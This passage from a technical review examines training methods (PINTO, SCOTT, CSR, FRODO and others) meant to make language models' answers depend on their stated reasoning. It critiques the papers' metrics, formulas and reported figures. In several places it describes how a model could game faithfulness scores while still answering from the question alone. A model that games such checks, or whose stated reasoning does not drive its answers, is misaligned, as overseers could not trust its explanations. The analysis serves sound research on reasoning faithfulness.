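| OpenBookQA | 4 | 55.9 | 56.7 / 17.0 | 58.9 / 18.0 |
| QASC | 8 | 35.6 | 37.5 / 37.9 | 37.8 / 39.0 |

Both scores rose on all four datasets, so the extra loss term did not reduce accuracy here. PINTO also beat the next best method by 0.3 to 2.5 points in all five tests where a model trained on one dataset answered questions from another. Its accuracy was modest even for the time. GPT-3, prompted to reason before answering, reached 73.5% on CommonsenseQA, although its LAS was only 1.4.

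An ablation supports the worry about masking. Masking alone gave a lower LAS than ordinary training on three of the four datasets (13.1 against 17.0 on OpenBookQA), while replacement alone gave a higher LAS on three of the four. The masked batches may strengthen the direct path. This is likelier than Wang and colleagues' explanation that replacement disturbs the meaning of the rationale more severely, because masking removes the meaning altogether. Still, masking can't be purely harmful, since combining the two gave a higher LAS than replacement alone on three datasets and the same LAS on the fourth.

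A stress test better shows how much the answers depend on the rationales. Wang and colleagues replaced each test question with a random one, kept the original answer choices, and had the large model write rationales for this mismatched pair, which they then gave to the small model. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.9 and 0.4 for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues present this large relative difference as evidence of greater faithfulness. But rationales for the wrong question did almost no harm, since PINTO still scored about 59% on CommonsenseQA, slightly above the model that had never seen a rationale.

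Accuracy somewhat understates the reaction, since some answers may have changed from wrong to right and offset changes in the other direction. PINTO's loss also targets confidence, which can fall a long way before the model picks a different choice. But a drop in confidence that leaves the answer the same makes no difference to someone who sees only the model's answers.

### A different answer for a different rationale

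SCOTT, which has the same lead researcher, trains a single student model, a 3-billion-parameter T5, to write its own rationale and then answer. The student learns from rationales written by a teacher model, GPT-NeoX, which is given the correct answer to each training question and prompted to justify it.

Language models often write poor rationales. Wang and colleagues read 100 rationales by GPT-3 and found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% didn't justify the answer. A student model trained on such examples learns that an answer need not be closely related to the rationale before it.

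To get better rationales, Wang and colleagues use contrastive decoding. At every step, the teacher computes the probability of each possible next token t twice, once with the right answer in its prompt and once with a wrong answer or none. It then picks the token with the highest value of:

log P(t | right answer) + log [P(t | right answer) / P(t | wrong answer)]

The second term favors tokens that are more likely with the right answer in the prompt than with the wrong one. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 with either answer, and another has 0.3 with the right answer and 0.05 with the wrong one. Ordinary decoding picks the first token, but contrastive decoding picks the second because its score is ln 0.3 + ln 6 = 0.59, compared with ln 0.4 + ln 1 = −0.92 for the first.

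One question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. With ordinary decoding, the teacher justified "no" by saying that the back is a body part, not a fruit. With contrastive decoding against the wrong answer, it wrote that the spine supports the body and that a person with back pain couldn't pick strawberries. In a human evaluation of StrategyQA rationales, contrastive decoding raised the share that supported their answer from 48% to 63%, though the three annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

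More than a third of the improved rationales therefore still failed to support their answer, which matters because the method trains the student to follow them. One contrastive rationale gives two figures as the reason a dozen pickles would be bad for hypertension: the recommended daily intake of sodium is 2,400 mg, and a dozen pickles contain about 0.5 g. By those figures, the pickles use up only about a fifth of the allowance. Training on this example teaches the student to follow the rationale's last line and disregard the arithmetic.

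The counterfactual part of the training uses the same teacher. For each question, the teacher also receives a wrong answer as if it were correct and writes a counterfactual rationale for it. The student then reads the question and this rationale, and training makes the wrong answer more likely:

counterfactual loss = −Σ log P(answer token | question, counterfactual rationale, earlier answer tokens)

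The sum covers only the answer tokens, so it doesn't train the student to write false rationales. The total loss adds this term to the ordinary supervised loss on the correct rationale and answer. Paul and colleagues later reused the counterfactual loss in their training method, FRODO.

This target is much stronger than PINTO's because the student has to produce a specific different answer. Suppose a yes-or-no question appears in training with two rationales, and the target answer is "yes" after one and "no" after the other. A student that ignores the rationale can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, so its lowest combined loss on the two answers is 2 × 0.693 = 1.386. A student that follows the rationale can bring that loss close to zero.

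Wang and colleagues then weakened this pressure by adding a bracketed keyword, either "Factual" or "Counterfactual", at the start of both the student's input and its output. The keyword marks the kind of rationale in the input and was meant to avoid confusing the student about its task. On a yes-or-no question, a student that knows the right answer can therefore bring both losses to zero without reading any rationale, by giving the right answer after "Factual" and the opposite one after "Counterfactual". Two of the four datasets, StrategyQA and the fact-checking set CREAK, have only two possible answers. CommonsenseQA and QASC have five and eight choices, so the student must read the counterfactual rationale to find out which wrong answer it supports, but it can still answer straight from the question whenever the keyword is "Factual".

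The student's dependence on the rationale may be limited to marked inputs, but this is an inference from the loss. None of the reported experiments trains a student without the keywords, or puts a counterfactual rationale after the word "Factual" to see which answer the student gives. The second test would be easy to run and would show whether the inference is correct.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the dependence isn't fully confined to the "Counterfactual" keyword. The student never practiced writing a rationale after that keyword, so the tests, in which it writes its own, almost certainly used the other one. In those tests, adding the counterfactual loss raised LAS on all four datasets and left accuracy about the same. It also made the students' accuracy fall further when Wang and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in their rationales with random ones, a kind of damage that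 SCOTT doesn't train on.

The LAS figures should be read with caution because Wang and colleagues use the plain gain in the simulator's accuracy, without Hase and colleagues' correction for rationales that give away the answer. Many of SCOTT's rationales give it away. The ones about strawberry picking, for example, end by stating that someone with back pain would not enjoy it or be able to do it. On such rationales, the score mainly measures whether the student's answer agrees with the rationale's last sentence. That agreement is worth having, but we learn little from it about the earlier steps.

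The choice of training data had a large effect even without the counterfactual loss. A student that learned from human rationales was slightly more accurate than the others, yet replacing half the tokens in its rationales lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA by only 1.1 points. Wang and colleagues argue that human rationales are less consistent with the answers than the teacher's are, so the student learned to treat producing a rationale and answering the question as separate tasks, and picked up statistical cues in the questions. Larger students were more accurate but had a lower LAS, presumably because they could answer more of the questions directly. Adding the counterfactual loss raised LAS at every size they tried.

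Wang and colleagues also tested whether correcting a rationale corrects the answer, one of the main practical reasons to want dependence. They replaced the student's rationale with one that the teacher had written with the right answer in its prompt, and measured how much accuracy improved. It improved most in students trained with the counterfactual loss. Comparing students trained with and without that loss is fair when the teacher's decoding method is the same. Comparisons between decoding methods are less clear, because each student received corrections in the style of its own training data, and some styles support the answer better than others. The corrections also often state the right answer, so a student could improve just by copying it. A harder test would correct one intermediate step, leave out the conclusion and check whether the student reaches the right answer.

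### Any other answer

CSR doesn't need a teacher to argue for wrong answers. It makes a small edit that breaks the logic of the model's own rationale, and rewards the model if its answer moves. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes a rationale T and an answer to question X.
2. A second, much smaller network, the editor, changes one or a few operators in the rationale to produce T′. In mathematics, an operator is a sign such as plus or minus. In logic, the editor may invert a rule or drop a premise, and in questions that draw on several documents it may swap the name that links them.
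3. A verifier checks that the original rationale was valid and that the edited one isn't. Depending on the domain, the verifier may be a set of rules, a program that derives the consequences of logical rules, or unit tests for code. If the check fails, the step uses only the ordinary loss.
4. The model reads the edited rationale and computes new probabilities for the answers.

The loss subtracts the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities, with a weight λ that Akter and colleagues set to 0.5:

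loss = −log p(correct answer | T, X) − λ × KL(p(Y | T, X) ‖ p(Y | T′, X))

Subtracting the divergence rewards movement, but it doesn't matter where the answer moves. In Akter and colleagues' example, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. The rationale ends with 20 − 8 = 12, and the editor turns the minus into a plus. Suppose the model gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.9 with the intact rationale, and 0.05 each to 28 and 7. After the edit:

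- If nothing changes, the divergence is 0 and the loss is 0.105.
- If 28 and 12 trade places, the divergence is 0.9 ln 18 − 0.05 ln 18 = 2.46 and the loss is 0.105 − 1.23 = −1.12.
- If 7 and 12 trade places, the divergence is again 2.46 and the loss is again −1.12.

The loss is the same whether the model answers 28, which follows from the edited sum, or 7, which has no basis. In arithmetic, a program could compute the answer that an edited rationale implies. A trainer could then use that answer as the target, as SCOTT does, while keeping CSR's small edits.

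The model trained with CSR answered 28, although the edited line still ended in 12. The number 28 appears nowhere in the rationale, so the model must have recalculated. The standard model may have answered 12 because it repaired the error, or because it copied the last number in the edited rationale. A model that copies its answer from the end of the rationale depends on it completely, but COS scores it as independent.

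The main experiments used Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023. Akter and colleagues compared CSR with standard fine-tuning and with two methods that give feedback on individual steps. The first, process supervision, trains on rationales whose steps are known to be correct. The second uses a process reward model, which is trained to score steps, to guide the training. The table gives accuracy, then COS, both in percent.

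| Dataset | Standard | Process supervision | Process reward model | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.3 / 22.4 | 82.1 / 45.7 | 81.7 / 52.3 | 80.5 / 85.1 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 78.1 / 25.1 | 78.9 / 43.2 | 78.4 / 49.8 | 77.2 / 84.6 |
| ProofWriter (logical deduction) | 76.8 / 19.8 | 77.5 / 41.3 | 77.1 / 47.9 | 76.1 / 82.3 |

COS rose by about 60 points on each dataset, while accuracy fell by less than one point, close to the reported margins of error. On GSM8K, a majority vote over several sampled answers reversed the loss, with CSR reaching 85.7% and standard fine-tuning 84.1%.

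The weight λ controls the trade-off between COS and accuracy. On GSM8K, a λ of 0.1 doubled COS to 45.2% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. COS peaked at 85.8% with λ at 0.6, then fell to 78.9% at 1.0, where accuracy had dropped to 76.8%. One possible reason is that KL divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep lowering its loss by making the original answer ever less likely after an edit. Jensen–Shannon divergence has a limit and did almost as well, with a COS of 83.7% and an accuracy of 80.3%.

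### Following the rationale or detecting the edit

CSR trains for nearly the same quantity that COS measures, so a large gain in COS mainly shows that the training achieved its objective. The comparison with process supervision is unfair because process supervision never trains on broken rationales. Even so, it raised COS by 18 to 23 points on the three datasets and slightly improved accuracy.

A model could also get a perfect score while depending very little on its rationale. Suppose it checks the rationale for a broken step, answers straight from the question if it finds none, and gives some other answer if it finds one. Its COS would be 100%. It would also pass the usual check that harmless edits don't change the answer, because paraphrasing a rationale doesn't break it. Yet every correct answer would come from the direct path between question and answer, and the rationale would only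 determine whether the model gave that answer or a different one.

Akter and colleagues have good evidence against a simpler version of this worry, that the model changes its answer after any edit, but their results don't rule out the original worry. On HotpotQA, the model trained with CSR kept its answer after 94.3% of paraphrases, compared with 78.2% for standard fine-tuning, and after 91.8% of additions of irrelevant text, compared with 71.4%.

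Akter and colleagues' analysis of failures gives some reason to suspect this. In 15.2% of the GSM8K cases, the edit changed an operator that the answer didn't depend on. A model that follows its rationale should keep its answer in these cases, but CSR's model changed it 47.3% of the time. They count this as a failure because the share is too low, but by the logic of their own method it is too high. In another 4.7% of cases, the rationale contained a second valid way to reach the answer, and the model still changed its answer about half the time.

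Akter and colleagues try to prevent gaming through the editor. They compared four ways of choosing the training edits on GSM8K:

| Training edits | COS |
|---|---|
| Random operator swaps | 61.2% |
| Fixed operator swaps | 71.3% |
| More varied operators | 82.1% |
| Learned editor | 85.1% |

The paper describes the model trained with fixed swaps as vulnerable to gaming and the one trained with the learned editor as genuinely faithful. But the only evidence for these labels is COS, which would also rise if a model merely detected damage to the rationale and changed its answer. The lower score with fixed swaps may just mean that those edits were less effective for training.

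The editor's training is also a problem. Akter and colleagues reward the editor for edits that produce a large divergence, with a small penalty for length. The model is also trained to increase the divergence, so the two networks share a goal. An editor meant to expose a model that ignores its rationale would instead search for broken steps that leave the answer unchanged. Theirs finds the places where the model already reacts. It aimed 72% of its edits at operators in the final step, compared with 30% for random edits.

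To save computing time, Akter and colleagues also start the CSR term only after a period of ordinary training, and apply it only to the last 30% or so of the operators. This cut the extra computing time for training on HotpotQA from 92.5% to 8.7% with almost no loss in COS. But CSR then gives the earlier steps little or no training, so a model could do well by paying attention only to its last line. Akter and colleagues do find that CSR works less well on rationales of more than eight steps, and recent reasoning models write far longer ones.

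The best evidence for CSR comes from kinds of edit that the model hadn't seen in training. On GSM8K, a model trained on edits to arithmetic signs changed its answer after 71.4% of edits to comparisons and 64.2% of edits to quantifiers such as "all" or "some". The figures for standard fine-tuning were 12.3% and 8.7%. On HotpotQA, a model trained on swapped names changed its answer after 76.8% of edits to words such as "before" and "after", and 73.5% of edits to causal connectives. These results show that the model hasn't simply memorized a list of signs, but a model that had learned to change its answer whenever it detected broken logic would produce the same results.

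The sensitivity carried over less well to new questions. After training on GSM8K, COS was 49.3% on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, and 51.7% on the algebra set AQuA. Those are gains of 21 and 18 points over standard fine-tuning, a third or less of the gain on GSM8K. A model that had learned to follow its sums would probably react to broken ones about as often on SVAMP, which uses the same four operators, as on GSM8K, but the rate fell from 85% to about half. Standard fine-tuning had a slightly higher COS on SVAMP than on GSM8K, so SVAMP isn't simply a set on which answers rarely change.

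CSR also depends on identifying which words are operators. Akter and colleagues report that more than 78% of the operators it edits must bear on the answer for CSR to beat training methods that delete parts of the rationale. The share was 82.7% on GSM8K but only 79.1% on HotpotQA. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, they used a program to find the operators without supervision. Its precision was 74.1%, and COS was 58.9%, compared with 67.3% for hand-picked operators. In dialogue and short stories, where operators are words such as "happy" or "then", CSR raised COS by only 13 points, to 41.7% and 36.8%.

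Given these results, researchers who train models with new methods should report two rates. The first is how often the answer changes to the one the edited rationale implies, which would distinguish a model that recalculates from one that only detects the damage. The second is how often the answer changes when the edit affects an irrelevant step. For arithmetic, a short program can measure both.

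### Two theorems about sensitivity

Akter and colleagues support CSR with two theorems. The first compares counterfactual sensitivity, the divergence after an edit, with two older measures. Comprehensiveness is the divergence after deleting a chosen set of tokens from the rationale, and sufficiency is the divergence after keeping only those tokens. (Jia and colleagues define "sufficiency" differently.) According to the theorem, if the edits alter the causes of the answer, counterfactual sensitivity is on average at least as large as either of the other measures.

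The proof has a gap because it goes from the claim that an edit can change the answer by an arbitrarily large amount to the assumption that an edit always changes it more than a deletion does. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with an intact rationale, 0.5 if the decisive step is missing, and 0.8 if that step has the wrong sign, because the model usually detects the error. With two possible answers, comprehensiveness is 0.37 and counterfactual sensitivity is 0.04. The theorem's assumptions allow this case, which is ordinary for a model that repairs an error. Even if the inequality held, larger values would not make counterfactual sensitivity a better measure.

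The second theorem is more important for training because it concerns whether CSR removes shortcuts. If the edits cover more than half of the operators and λ is large enough, the trained model should be far more sensitive to its rationale than to any shortcut, such as matching keywords in the question.

According to the argument, editing a rationale doesn't change the question, so a shortcut through the question stays the same. The CSR term would therefore strengthen the model's response to the rationale and give the shortcut no training signal. Even then, the ordinary loss would still reward the shortcut for every right answer it produced. The argument also assumes that the shortcut and the rationale affect the answer separately. A model with an alarm combines them, using the shortcut when the rationale is intact and abandoning it when the rationale is broken. This model has a very low loss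 and relies on the shortcut for all its correct answers.

CSR does somewhat discourage shortcuts in practice. A model that always answers from the question gets no reward from the divergence term, so it has to start using its rationale in some way to earn that reward. The theorem doesn't establish how the model will use it. Akter and colleagues describe the theory as guiding principles rather than formal guarantees, although they promise guarantees in their introduction.

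### Inconsistencies in the CSR results

Several of the CSR figures are inconsistent. Akter and colleagues report the standard model's COS on GSM8K as 22.4% in one table and 15.7% in another, although both tables list its accuracy as 81.3%. They claim in their summary a gain of up to 70 points, which matches only the lower figure, since the gain from 22.4% is 62.7 points.

A more serious conflict concerns process supervision. The failure analysis divides the whole GSM8K test set into four groups. Process supervision has a COS of at least 47.9% in every group, but its overall score in the main results is 45.7%, which is inconsistent because an average can't be lower than all of its parts. The same problem occurs on HotpotQA, where the lowest group score is 44.2% and the overall score is 43.2%. These conflicts don't directly affect CSR's own scores, but they do affect the comparison used to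 show its advantage.

An accuracy of 81.3% on GSM8K is also surprisingly high for Llama-2-13B after three rounds of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. If this baseline is overstated, a drop of less than a point is hard to interpret.

*Causal Consistency Regularization*, the revised and retitled January 2026 version of Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), repeats the headline gain of up to 70 points and puts the training overhead at about 9%. It also states that CSR transfers across model families with 94.2% to 96.7% success. That range matches the earlier figures for how often the mathematical and logical operators worked unchanged on other models, such as Mistral and Llama 3. It doesn't mean that the learned sensitivity transfers. The revised summary claims reliability only for mathematics, formal logic and code, where a program can verify that an edit broke the reasoning.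 That restriction fits the weaker results on dialogue and stories.

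## Preference optimization and mediation losses: FRODO

SCOTT trains a model to give a wrong answer when the rationale supports that answer. FRODO (Paul et al., 2024) reuses this loss and adds two others. One uses DPO to improve the rationales. The other targets the indirect effect, the part of the question's influence on the answer that passes through the rationale. Only some of these losses can make an answer depend on a rationale, and the published formula for one of them would reduce that dependence.

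### Swapping rationales in twelve models

Paul and colleagues designed FRODO after measuring how much twelve existing models used their rationales. They took 500 questions from StrategyQA, 300 from GSM8K and 175 from a set on causal understanding, and altered a copy of each so that its answer changed. GPT-4 rewrote the StrategyQA and causal questions, and a program replaced the numbers in the GSM8K problems. The researchers then removed poor rewrites by hand.

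Each version of a question had its own rationale. Swapping only the rationale gives the indirect effect on the answer, and swapping only the question gives the direct effect.

The largest models wrote both rationales themselves, which gives what Paul and colleagues call natural effects. Most of the smaller models couldn't write coherent rationales without examples, so GPT-4 wrote them instead, which gives what Paul and colleagues call "controlled" effects. Pearl uses "controlled" differently, for a direct effect measured with the mediator held at a chosen value. His framework has no controlled indirect effect. The table shows selected effects in percentage points.

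| Model | Author of the rationales | StrategyQA, indirect / direct | GSM8K, indirect / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 40.0 / 22.2 | 21.0 / 30.0 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 15.3 / 9.1 | 56.3 / 1.0 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 2.6 / 13.6 | 57.8 / 16.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 24.5 / 25.0 | 27.5 / 8.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 | 8.4 / 30.5 | 1.4 / 36.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | GPT-4 | 36.9 / 35.7 | 31.2 / 12.2 |

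All of these models are now several generations old, so the figures are history. They are still useful for showing what the measure captures.

GPT-4 was more accurate than ChatGPT on GSM8K, but its indirect effect there was much lower. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 treated the swapped steps as incorrect and wrote correct ones. The mismatch was easy to notice because the numbers in the rationale no longer matched those in the question. ChatGPT mostly followed whichever rationale it received. Its direct effect was 1 point, meaning that its answers barely changed when the numbers in the question changed and the rationale stayed the same. By this measure ChatGPT depends on its rationale far more than GPT-4 does, but following a swapped rationale also leads it to solve the wrong problem. GPT-4 wrote out its corrections, so its answers did follow from its written reasoning, though not from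 the swapped steps.

The scoring can also reward models for changing an answer they should have kept. One StrategyQA question asks whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without a rest. The correct answer is yes, since the distance is 7,670 km and an albatross can cover 15,000 km. The counterfactual rationale says that the bird couldn't do it if the distance were more than 15,000 km. GPT-4 and ChatGPT changed their answers to "no", which Paul and colleagues marked as right, while Llama-3-70B kept "yes", which they marked as wrong. But the rationale is conditional and its condition is false, so it gives no reason to change the answer.

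The study's evidence is weaker than it looks for the conclusion that training on human feedback makes models rely more on the question than on the rationale. The best evidence is Llama-2-7B, whose indirect effect on GSM8K was 27.5 points before it was trained into a chat model and 1.4 afterward. But that training also included ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. Stable Vicuna, which was also trained on human feedback, had an indirect effect of 45.1 points on GSM8K and a direct effect of only 2.4.

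The second conclusion is that longer reasoning is less faithful. Llama-3-70B's indirect effect fell from 67 points on two-step GSM8K problems to zero on seven-step ones. However, the indirect effect is a loss of accuracy, so it can't exceed the model's initial accuracy. A model that fails every seven-step problem has an indirect effect of zero however closely it follows its rationales. Paul and colleagues give a similar explanation for the small effects on causal understanding, where the smaller models did little better than guessing.

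### One model writes and another answers

FRODO uses two small models. The first reads the question and writes a rationale, and the second reads the question and the rationale and chooses an answer. In the main experiments, the two models are the same size, either T5-large with 770 million parameters or a T5 with 3 billion.

The first model learns by supervised fine-tuning on rationales that GPT-3 wrote, then by DPO on pairs of rationales. In each pair, the preferred rationale is correct and the rejected one is either counterfactual or irrelevant to the question. For example, when the question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, the correct rationale describes Poseidon as the god of the sea and Vulcan as the god of fire and the forge, which supports "no". The counterfactual rationale describes Vulcan as a god of the sea too, which supports "yes".

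Let P(r | x) be the probability that the model gives to rationale r for question x, and P₀(r | x) the same probability before DPO began. DPO treats the following quantity as a reward:

reward(r) = β × log [P(r | x) / P₀(r | x)]

The loss for a pair is:

DPO loss = −log σ(reward(preferred) − reward(rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and Paul and colleagues set β to 0.25. At the start, both rewards are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training makes the correct rationale about Vulcan four times as likely as before and the counterfactual one a quarter as likely. The rewards then differ by 0.25 × ln 16 = 0.693, and the loss falls to −ln 0.667 = 0.405.

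No answer appears anywhere in this loss. It makes good rationales more likely, but it can't affect how the second model uses them.

### Three losses for the model that answers

The second model learns from a weighted sum of three terms. Write r⁺ for the correct rationale and r⁻ for the counterfactual one. For the question about Poseidon and Vulcan:

- answer loss = −log P("no" | x, r⁺)
- counterfactual loss = −log P("yes" | x, r⁻)
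- margin loss = max(0, IE + m), where m = 1

The answer loss is the ordinary supervised loss. The counterfactual loss comes from SCOTT, but FRODO's formula doesn't include SCOTT's keywords, so the model has to learn from the rationale when to switch answers.

IE in the margin loss stands for the indirect effect, which Paul and colleagues calculate here from the model's logits. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With h for the logit of the right answer:

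IE = h("no" | x, r⁺) − h("no" | x, r⁻)

A large IE means the correct rationale supports "no" much more strongly than the counterfactual one does. Paul and colleagues write that they want to maximize this margin, but training minimizes the loss, max(0, IE + 1), which grows as IE grows. The loss reaches zero only when IE is −1 or lower, which means the model favors "no" more after reading the counterfactual rationale, that Vulcan is a god of the sea, than after reading the correct one.

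The usual margin ranking loss has a minus sign, max(0, m − IE), and is zero when IE is at least m. The table compares the two versions for three hypothetical models, all of which give "no" a probability of 0.9 after the correct rationale. For simplicity, the logit of "yes" is always 0.

| Model | P("no") after r⁻ | Counterfactual loss | IE | Margin loss as printed | Margin loss with a minus sign |
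|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rationale | 0.9 | 2.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reacts slightly | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| Follows the rationale | 0.1 | 0.11 | 4.39 | 5.39 | 0 |

The answer loss is 0.11 for all three. With equal weights, the total loss in the printed version is 3.41 for the model that ignores its rationale and 5.61 for the model that follows it. With the minus sign, the totals are 3.41 and 0.22.

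The plus sign in this formula is probably a misprint, although it appears in both the conference proceedings and the preprint by Paul and colleagues. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a margin ranking loss that takes a label and a margin, as FRODO's formula does, but uses a minus sign. The results also fit the minus sign. With a plus sign, the margin loss would push the indirect effect down, so removing it should have raised the measured effect. Removing it instead lowered the effect from 39.9 to 36.2 points on StrategyQA and from 31.2 to 30.6 on QuaRel, a set of two-choice questions about simple physical relationships. Implementations based on the paper should therefore use the minus sign.

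Even if the margin loss has the right sign, a model could satisfy it without changing any answer, by raising all its logits by 1 after a correct rationale. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This wouldn't affect the counterfactual loss, because it uses probabilities.

### Accuracy against ordinary fine-tuning

The natural baseline is the same two-model arrangement with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on rationales. The table gives accuracy in percent with T5-large.

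| Method | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on rationales | 63.6 | 77.7 | 65.5 | 59.4 |
| FRODO | 68.4 | 83.4 | 70.2 | 64.2 |
| FRODO without DPO | 66.2 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 62.4 |
| FRODO without counterfactual loss | 65.2 | 82.1 | 66.4 | 60.1 |
| FRODO without margin loss | 65.5 | 81.3 | 66.2 | 62.1 |

FRODO improved accuracy by 5 points on average. Removing DPO lowered the average by 1.8 points, removing the margin loss by 2.8, and removing the counterfactual loss by 3.1. Training for dependence therefore didn't reduce accuracy here and may have increased it, but FRODO's second model is also trained on more data than the baseline, since every question comes with counterfactual rationales. A baseline trained with the same amount of extra text would show how much of the gain comes from the losses.

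FRODO also improved two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Mistral, by 1.4 to 8.8 points on all four datasets. On GSM8K, Llama-2 rose from 17.8% to 21.1% and Mistral from 40.4% to 44.6%.

FRODO's largest reported gain is also the least convincing. With the 3-billion-parameter T5, FRODO reached 82.1% on StrategyQA and the baseline reached 65.1%. But in a separate transfer test, the same kind of baseline scored 67.6% on StrategyQA after training on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Training on StrategyQA itself should give a higher score than that, so something probably went wrong with the 65.1% baseline.

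FRODO transfers to other datasets only slightly better than the baseline. After training on OpenBookQA, it scored 69.4% on StrategyQA, 1.8 points more than the baseline. After training on QASC, it scored 56.2% on StrategyQA, compared with 53.2% for the baseline and about 50% for guessing yes or no. After training on StrategyQA, it scored 53.2% on causal understanding, compared with 51.0% for the baseline. If that test used the same 175 questions as the mediation study, the difference is about four questions.

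### Which losses produce dependence

To test whether the trained models' answers depended on the stated reasoning, Paul and colleagues gave the models correct and counterfactual rationales from GPT-4 and measured the indirect effect in percentage points of accuracy.

| Method | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without rationales | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Fine-tuning on rationales | 32.2 | 29.2 |
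| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without margin loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

GPT-4 wrote the rationales, so this test did not use FRODO's DPO-trained first model. Any gain in dependence comes from the two losses added to the second model, and the counterfactual loss matters more. On QuaRel, removing it eliminated the gain over the baseline.

The gain may be smaller than it looks, because these scores measure lost accuracy and FRODO had more accuracy to lose. The improvement on StrategyQA is for the larger T5, whose reported accuracy is 82.1% with FRODO and 65.1% with the baseline. If the models started the test from those accuracies, FRODO and the baseline each lost 49% of their correct answers when given counterfactual rationales. The same calculation for QuaRel gives 33% for FRODO and 35% for the baseline. The starting accuracies in this test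 may have differed, since GPT-4's correct rationales could have helped the baseline more. Paul and colleagues report only the difference in accuracy between correct and counterfactual rationales, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

As with CSR, a model could get a high score by answering from the question alone and switching its answer whenever it detects a false statement in the rationale. The test can't rule this out because the questions in both datasets have only two possible answers. A test on OpenBookQA or QASC, which have more choices, could check whether the model picks the particular wrong answer that the rationale supports.

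One published example suggests that the direct path from question to answer remains after training. In a QuaRel question, carpet is rougher than skin, and the task is to decide whether a kitten generates more or less heat when it scratches the carpet. FRODO's rationale is only that a cat generates heat when it scratches a surface. This doesn't favor either answer, yet the second model correctly chose "more heat". It either guessed or worked out the answer from the question.

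The evidence that DPO improves the rationales is modest. Paul and colleagues read 100 rationales for each of two datasets. On QuaRel, they judged 77% relevant with DPO and 74% without it. On OpenBookQA, they judged 59% relevant with DPO and 54% without it. With samples of this size, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

DPO can also favor a rationale that leads to the right answer for the wrong reason. Asked whether the Illuminati card game is still popular, the model without DPO wrote only that the game came out in the 1980s. The DPO model added that the game was discontinued in the 1990s, and FRODO then gave the expected answer, "no". But the reference rationale mentions an edition from 2007, so the added claim appears to be false.

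FRODO's LAS on StrategyQA was 35.4, compared with 31.3 for fine-tuning on rationales, 29.4 for SCOTT and 1.1 for prompting without training. Paul and colleagues attribute the increase to DPO, but they didn't calculate LAS without DPO, so the losses on the second model could also explain it. As in the SCOTT experiments, the score isn't corrected for rationales that give away the answer. Paul and colleagues note that rationales for multiple-choice questions often give it away, and that the baseline learned to copy it.

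### GRPO and DPO without a target for dependence

Preference training doesn't require counterfactual rationales. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compared ordinary DPO and GRPO on four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. DPO used about 1,200 pairs of better and worse solutions to GSM8K problems. GRPO used a similar number of problems, with four responses to each and rewards for the right format, a correct answer and valid numbers.

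They concluded that GRPO produces more faithful reasoning than DPO in larger models. At 14 billion parameters, GRPO and DPO were about equally accurate (75.5% and 74.0%), but GRPO scored higher on both measures of faithfulness. One measure uses a language model trained on logical inference to check whether the rationale entails a reference explanation (0.491 for GRPO and 0.314 for DPO). The other uses a larger model to rate the rationale's coherence and correctness (0.748 and 0.576).

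Neither measure shows whether the answer depends on the rationale. A model could write a correct solution, derive its answer from the question alone, and still score perfectly on both. Mohammadi and colleagues write that GRPO's reasoning reflects the model's internal decisions more faithfully, but they don't test this by editing rationales, planting hints, or any other method.

The comparison is also a weak test of which method produces better rationales. The two methods used different training data and signals, and the test had only 200 questions. The 3-billion-parameter models scored far below the 1.5-billion-parameter ones, 5.5% against 25.0% with GRPO and 16.5% against 31.5% with DPO. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to training settings that didn't suit the larger models. The comparison doesn't include results for the models before training, so it doesn't show whether either method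 improved anything.

### Training on counterfactual questions

*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses similar vocabulary but has a different goal, which is to train models to answer questions about what would have happened if something had been different.

In one of their puzzles, a host hands out candies at a party. Anna is happy with at least 4 candies and Bill with at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10. Suppose Anna gets 3, Bill 7 and Dave 2. The factual question is whether Dave is happy, and the answer is no. The counterfactual question is whether Dave would be happy if Anna were happy regardless of her candies, and the answer is yes.

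Hüyük and colleagues train on such questions with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO. In their most elaborate version, the model answers both questions together, and DPO trains it to favor pairs of answers that are correct about whether Anna's happiness was necessary or sufficient for Dave's. Averaged over three more realistic problems, this roughly halved the model's errors on the kind of question it had trained on. But when the test kept the same cause and asked about a different effect, the trained model made twice as many errors as the original.

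The counterfactuals here change the situation in the question, whereas SCOTT and FRODO change the rationale and leave the question alone. A model can answer every counterfactual question correctly by going directly from the question to the answer, without using its stated reasoning. In the supervised version, the training answers begin with "Yes" or "No", so any explanation comes too late to influence the answer. The method may improve causal reasoning, but it doesn't train the model to make its answers depend on its stated reasoning.

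### When preference training hides what influenced the answer

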